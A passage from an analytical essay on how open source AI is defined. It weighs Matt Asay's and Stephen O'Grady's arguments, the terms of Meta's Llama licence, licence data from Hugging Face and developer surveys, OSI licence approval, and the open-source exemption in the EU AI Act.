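| Open source AI | Required | Required, unless sharing is legally or technically impossible; a description then takes its place | Open source |
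| Open weights AI | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights available AI | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for example by businesses or in certain countries |

The tier called simply "open source AI" is stricter about data than the OSI's definition. The publisher with the back catalogue would have to release the text or drop to "open weights", while the hospital could still qualify. O'Grady's summary, that this tier "may or may not include training data", makes it sound looser than it is.

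The scheme has its own gaps. The ministers did not explain what makes sharing "technically impossible", so a company might try to claim that its dataset is too big. Their glossary repeats most of the OSI's wording on data information but omits the aim of building a substantially equivalent system, so it is less clear how much detail is enough.

Kühn predicted that the OSI would find it nearly impossible to tighten its definition once companies relied on it. Version 1.0 has not changed, but the OSI showed that it could accept a narrower exception when it helped write the G7's rule.

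The ministers also wrote that the openness of an AI "is not binary", which is nearly what Asay had argued in 2022. The OSI helped draft this, although Maffulli had been telling audiences only a year earlier that open source was a threshold. Asay was right that a single yes-or-no label hides differences that matter to users. A developer choosing between OLMo and DeepSeek's R1 learns more from the tiers than from hearing that one is open source.

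The scheme gives much less support to the rest of his argument. Each tier has its own pass-or-fail test, and only the top two carry the name "open source", so the scheme keeps the threshold Maffulli defended. The G7 also kept the old rule against restrictions on use, so the licence for Meta's Llama models puts them in the lowest tier. The public API access that Asay thought was "probably OK" in 2022 does not qualify for any tier, since even the lowest requires the developer to release the weights.

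## Whether developers care about the definition, and who gets to set it

Meta's Llama licence, which puts the models in the G7's lowest tier, was also Asay's main example when he argued that developers care little about such distinctions. He first argued this in *The open source licensing war is over*, published in July 2023, shortly after Meta released Llama 2. He accepted that Llama 2 was not open source under the Open Source Definition (OSD), and that people who wanted Meta to stop using the term were right "in a pedantic sort of way". But he thought their complaint was irrelevant, because developers had spent years choosing software that was "open enough".

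Part of his evidence was that millions of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub have no licence. RedMonk's *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026) puts the share at probably 80% or more. But a project without a licence is less open than Llama 2, because other people have no permission to reuse its code. Many of these projects are presumably coursework and experiments that nobody else needs.

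The licences on code that others build on are better evidence. RedMonk looked at seven package repositories, where programmers get ready-made components, and found that the packages tended towards permissive licences. Source-available licences, the nearest formal equivalent of "open enough", were too rare to measure reliably.

Asay also described a survey from his time at AWS that asked developers what they valued most in open source leadership. The top answer was that a cloud provider "makes it easy to deploy my preferred open source software in the cloud". Contributing code to well-known projects did not make the top three. The survey is weak evidence about licences, because the developers were rating cloud companies and the top answer assumes they already prefer some open source software. Asay also did not say how many developers responded.

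### What the Llama licence restricts

In a reposted copy of the 2023 column, Asay writes that the only restriction on Llama 2 is that "it can't be used for commercial purposes". This is wrong, because Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets people use, copy, modify and distribute the model, with no general ban on commercial use. A company needs separate permission only if its products had more than 700 million users in the month before Llama 2 came out. Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023), a blog post from the week of the release, quoted the clause and called the licence "Open for Everyone Other Than Really Large Rivals".

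The mistake also contradicts Asay's conclusion, which the licence's actual terms support better. He ended the column by saying Llama 2 was open enough for 99.999% of developers to use with "unfettered access", which could hardly be true if none of them could use it commercially.

Asay had the license terms right by late 2024. In *The future of open source will be messy*, he called the user limit "a meaningless footnote" for 99.99% of the people developing with Llama. He gave no source for that figure, but he is surely about right that the limit affects very few of them. Meta counts users at a version's release date, so a start-up that passes 700 million users years later can go on using that version. It would have to check again for each new version, since Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same clause with a later date.

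Other terms affect far more people. The Llama 2 licence forbids using the model's output to improve a different language model. A company with a hundred customers would break the licence if it trained a Mistral model on sample support answers written by Llama 2. Meta also bans some uses outright, including military work and operating critical infrastructure. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* objects that some of the banned uses could be highly beneficial to society.

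With Llama 4, Meta went further and withheld the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. Asay's figure covers only one clause of a licence that Meta rewrites with every version, so a developer unaffected by the licence today may be restricted by the next one.

### Why companies want the name

The research firm Forrester answered Asay by name in *Open Source Under Attack* in August 2023. The paper argues that the question does matter, because companies with "halfway licenses" clearly want developers to see their products as open source and benefit from the goodwill attached to the term. It suggests calling such products "ajar source".

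Asay came to accept some of this. In the late 2024 column he wrote that Meta's insistence on the term suggests "that openness does matter", and that companies feel they must at least acknowledge open source, even if only as marketing. He also said plainly that Llama was not open source by the OSI's definition. This leaves him with the narrower claim that developers like openness but do not need it to match that definition.

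There is decent evidence for the "collective shrug" Asay described. According to McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, the open source AI tools that enterprises used most in January 2025 came from large technology companies, with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as the examples. Both have custom licences that restrict use, but McKinsey still called them open source.

One piece of Asay's evidence now looks less convincing. He quoted Rowan Trollope, the chief executive of Redis, as saying that the average developer really cares about capability. Within months of the column, Redis went back to offering an open source licence.

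### What a shared definition saves

Stephen O'Grady agrees with Asay that developers don't care much about licensing. In RedMonk's *Why Open Source Matters* (2023), a reply to Asay, he argues that developers don't need to care because the Open Source Definition already forbids the terms that would cause them trouble. He compares Asay's reasoning to saying that climate change doesn't matter because most citizens ignore it. In an interview for Changelog's *Open source is at a crossroads*, he called Asay's argument "nonsense".

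O'Grady argues that restrictions on who may use software are harder to follow than restrictions on what people do with the code. A programmer can tell whether they have changed a file, but may not know their employer's revenue or whether its lawyers would say it competes with the licensor. One of the Changelog hosts gave the example of JSHint, a tool that checks JavaScript code. Its otherwise standard licence said that people must use it "for good, not evil", which put off so many potential users that a later maintainer tracked down all the past contributors to get the line removed.

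OSI board members made the same case the day after they released the AI definition, as Brockmeier reported in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (2024). Pamela Chestek said the aim of the OSD was "frictionless adoption". Thierry Carrez did not want to return to the 1990s, when developers had to look up the licence of every piece of code.

This argument is somewhat weaker for AI than for ordinary software. An application can easily contain several hundred packages, and nobody wants to read that many licences, but the same application may use only two or three models. Reading Meta's licence once is a modest burden for a company that depends on Llama.

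The burden grows when models are built from other models. One person might fine-tune Llama, a second might shrink the result, and a third might upload it under a new name. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that some models carry an Apache licence although their developers trained them using Llama. Those developers cannot grant rights they never had, so anyone who relies on the Apache label may be breaking Meta's terms without knowing it.

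O'Grady also asks what would happen if every project followed Meta's example, and imagines a Linux that Facebook could use but Amazon, Google and Microsoft could not. He discloses that those three companies are RedMonk customers and that Meta is not. His argument doesn't depend on these relationships, but the three are the sort of companies that Meta's user limit is aimed at.

### Licences on Hugging Face

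Gabriel Toscano, a public policy student at Duke University working with the OSI, searched Hugging Face for models with the word "open" in their name or description and found 20,069. In *open source ai discovery* (2025), Toscano reports that 58% of these had no known licence, 23.4% used Apache and 5.4% used MIT.

This is not a random sample, and Toscano admitted that the search caught some models that did not belong. It was also a smaller share of the site's models than Toscano thought. *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, the Open Source Initiative's write-up of the talk, gives Toscano's estimate as roughly a tenth, but RedMonk's count of about 2.9 million models in May 2026 would make it less than 1%. Toscano has since given an updated talk, according to the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026).

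RedMonk scanned the whole site and found similar results. Almost 70% of the models had no licence, and more than two-thirds of the licensed models had an OSI-approved licence. The proportion was similar in Toscano's sample, at about 69% of licensed models.

Most people who publish a model don't give it a licence, as Asay would expect, but most of those who do choose one that meets the OSI's old standard. That doesn't prove they care about the standard, since O'Grady himself says many developers simply copied the licence of a project they admired. Such a licence also isn't enough to make a model open source AI.

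Uploads are also a poor guide to which models people use. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites data showing that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face. The licences on those few matter far more than the licences on the rest, and large companies are less generous with them. Toscano found that these companies generally put their biggest "open" models under custom licences and used standard ones for smaller or older models. None of the 70 Meta models in a separate search had an Apache or MIT licence.

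### What developers use and why

RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, from September 2026, classifies 51% of the 96 models it tracks as "open in some fashion". The share was 59% in O'Grady's mid-2026 survey of 68 models, but the lists differ, so this may not be a real decline. Both figures measure what companies release, which limits what developers can choose.

Surveys are better evidence of developers' preferences. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Only 51% of those using open models had put them into production, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

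Asay's view fits well with Mozilla's report that cost and privacy were the developers' top reasons for choosing models. Open weights can help with both, because a company can run the model on its own machines or choose a cheap host, and neither benefit requires the training data or an OSI-approved licence.

The survey provides less evidence on whether licences matter. Infrastructure costs came first, at 27%, in Mozilla's table of difficulties with open models, but the table has no entry for licence terms, so respondents may not have been able to choose them. SlashData's Álvaro Ruiz Cubero says "buyers" are prioritising licensing terms (31%) and ownership (26%), but Mozilla's announcement doesn't define "buyers" or list the other options. The people who approve purchases could plausibly worry about terms that programmers ignore.

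Usage figures are consistent with the reasons developers give. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, had open weights in August 2026. The Open Source Initiative found that half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report had an approved licence, and took this as a sign that developers want to signal openness. The figure equally suggests that a model can be widely used without one.

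Asay predicted in late 2024 that developers would stay with Llama, whatever its licence, as long as it let them build AI applications quickly. Seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's top ten were Chinese, so most of this traffic had gone to models other than Llama. That is consistent with developers choosing models for quality and price. But some of the Chinese models also have more permissive licences than Llama, which could also explain the shift, and the usage figures can't separate the two explanations.

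### After Llama

Meta has since provided a test of what developers lose when a company changes its mind. In spring 2026 it announced Muse Spark, the successor to Llama, as a closed model that was "not suitable for open sourcing". In August it promised to release the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model derived from Spark, under the Apache licence, and then announced a newer version whose weights would also arrive "soon". Meta had released neither set of weights when RedMonk wrote about them on 3 September. It may have released some since then, because *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture from late October, lists Muse among the open-weight families.

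Developers who had built on Llama could keep using it after Meta closed its next model, because the Llama 2 licence runs until a user breaks its terms or sues Meta over intellectual property. But they lost the prospect of a better free model from Meta. An OSI-approved licence would not have prevented this, because no definition obliges a company to keep releasing models.

In ordinary software, the usual protection is a fork. When HashiCorp restricted the licence of Terraform, a tool for setting up servers, a group of developers took the last open version and kept working on it themselves. OSI board member Tracy Hinds told the audience in Raleigh that "Can I fork it?" is also the right question for AI.

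Developers can fork Llama in the sense that they can keep fine-tuning the last weights Meta published. But a much better model normally requires a new training run, which few of them could afford. The code and data information required by the OSI's definition would make that run easier to plan, but not much cheaper. An open source licence therefore protects developers less from a company's change of policy in AI than it does in software. This supports Asay's scepticism about the label, though he did not make this argument himself.

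Switching is often easier, too. A developer who reaches models through a service like OpenRouter can move to a competitor fairly quickly if a good one exists. People who have spent months fine-tuning a particular model have more to lose, and so does anyone whose next upgrade comes with new restrictions. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a more restrictive licence than K2, according to RedMonk.

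### Who decides

In his late 2024 column, Asay also wrote that it was hard to blame Meta for refusing to let the OSI police the term "open source" in a field "where Meta is the expert", given how the OSI had handled the cloud. But Meta's expertise is in building models, and whether Amazon should be able to use Llama on the same terms as a student is a question about rights. Meta also has a commercial interest in the answer.

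His argument about power is stronger. The OSI has no trademark on the words "open source", and Chestek said that it relies largely on "communal shaming". This sometimes works. A Changelog host recalled that the software company Sentry called its Codecov product open source when it published the code under a restrictive licence, then changed the wording and apologised. But in 2023 the OSI asked Meta to correct its description of Llama 2, and Meta was still calling Llama open source more than a year later.

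Kyle Mitchell also doubts that the OSI has much leverage, and he objects to the AI definition's demand for OSI approval. In *Open Source When We Say So*, he points out that the OSI has refused to approve software licences that met its own definition because they duplicated existing ones, so a licence could be open source without OSI approval. Under the AI definition, a developer could release everything under a new licence that lets anyone do anything, and the result would still not be open source AI until the OSI approved the licence.

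Something close to this has now happened with OpenMDW, a licence the Linux Foundation wrote specifically for models. By September 2026 it covered 19 models from the chipmaker Nvidia, as well as some from IBM and others. The foundation submitted version 1.1 to the OSI in mid-August, and RedMonk reports that the discussion had passed 90 messages and that approval was uncertain. As Asay would have predicted, Nvidia and IBM did not wait for the OSI's approval, but the Linux Foundation evidently thought it was still worth having.

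Governments have more power over the term than either side. Sayeed Choudhury of the OSI's board said in Raleigh that one reason to write a definition was that regulators had begun using "open-source AI" without defining it. The EU's AI Act does set some conditions. It normally requires companies that offer general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the models. It waives both duties if the company publishes the weights and basic information about the architecture, and releases the model under a free and open source licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it. The waiver excludes models that the Act classes as a systemic risk, and every company must still publish a summary of its training content.

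A licence that excludes some users would probably not qualify for the Act's exemption. Llama's limit of 700 million users may matter to almost no one who builds on it, but Meta could lose the exemption because of it. The Act's conditions are also looser than the OSI's, since they don't require the training code or a detailed description of the data. DeepSeek's R1, which has an MIT licence and published weights, could therefore count as open source under European law while failing the OSI's definition.
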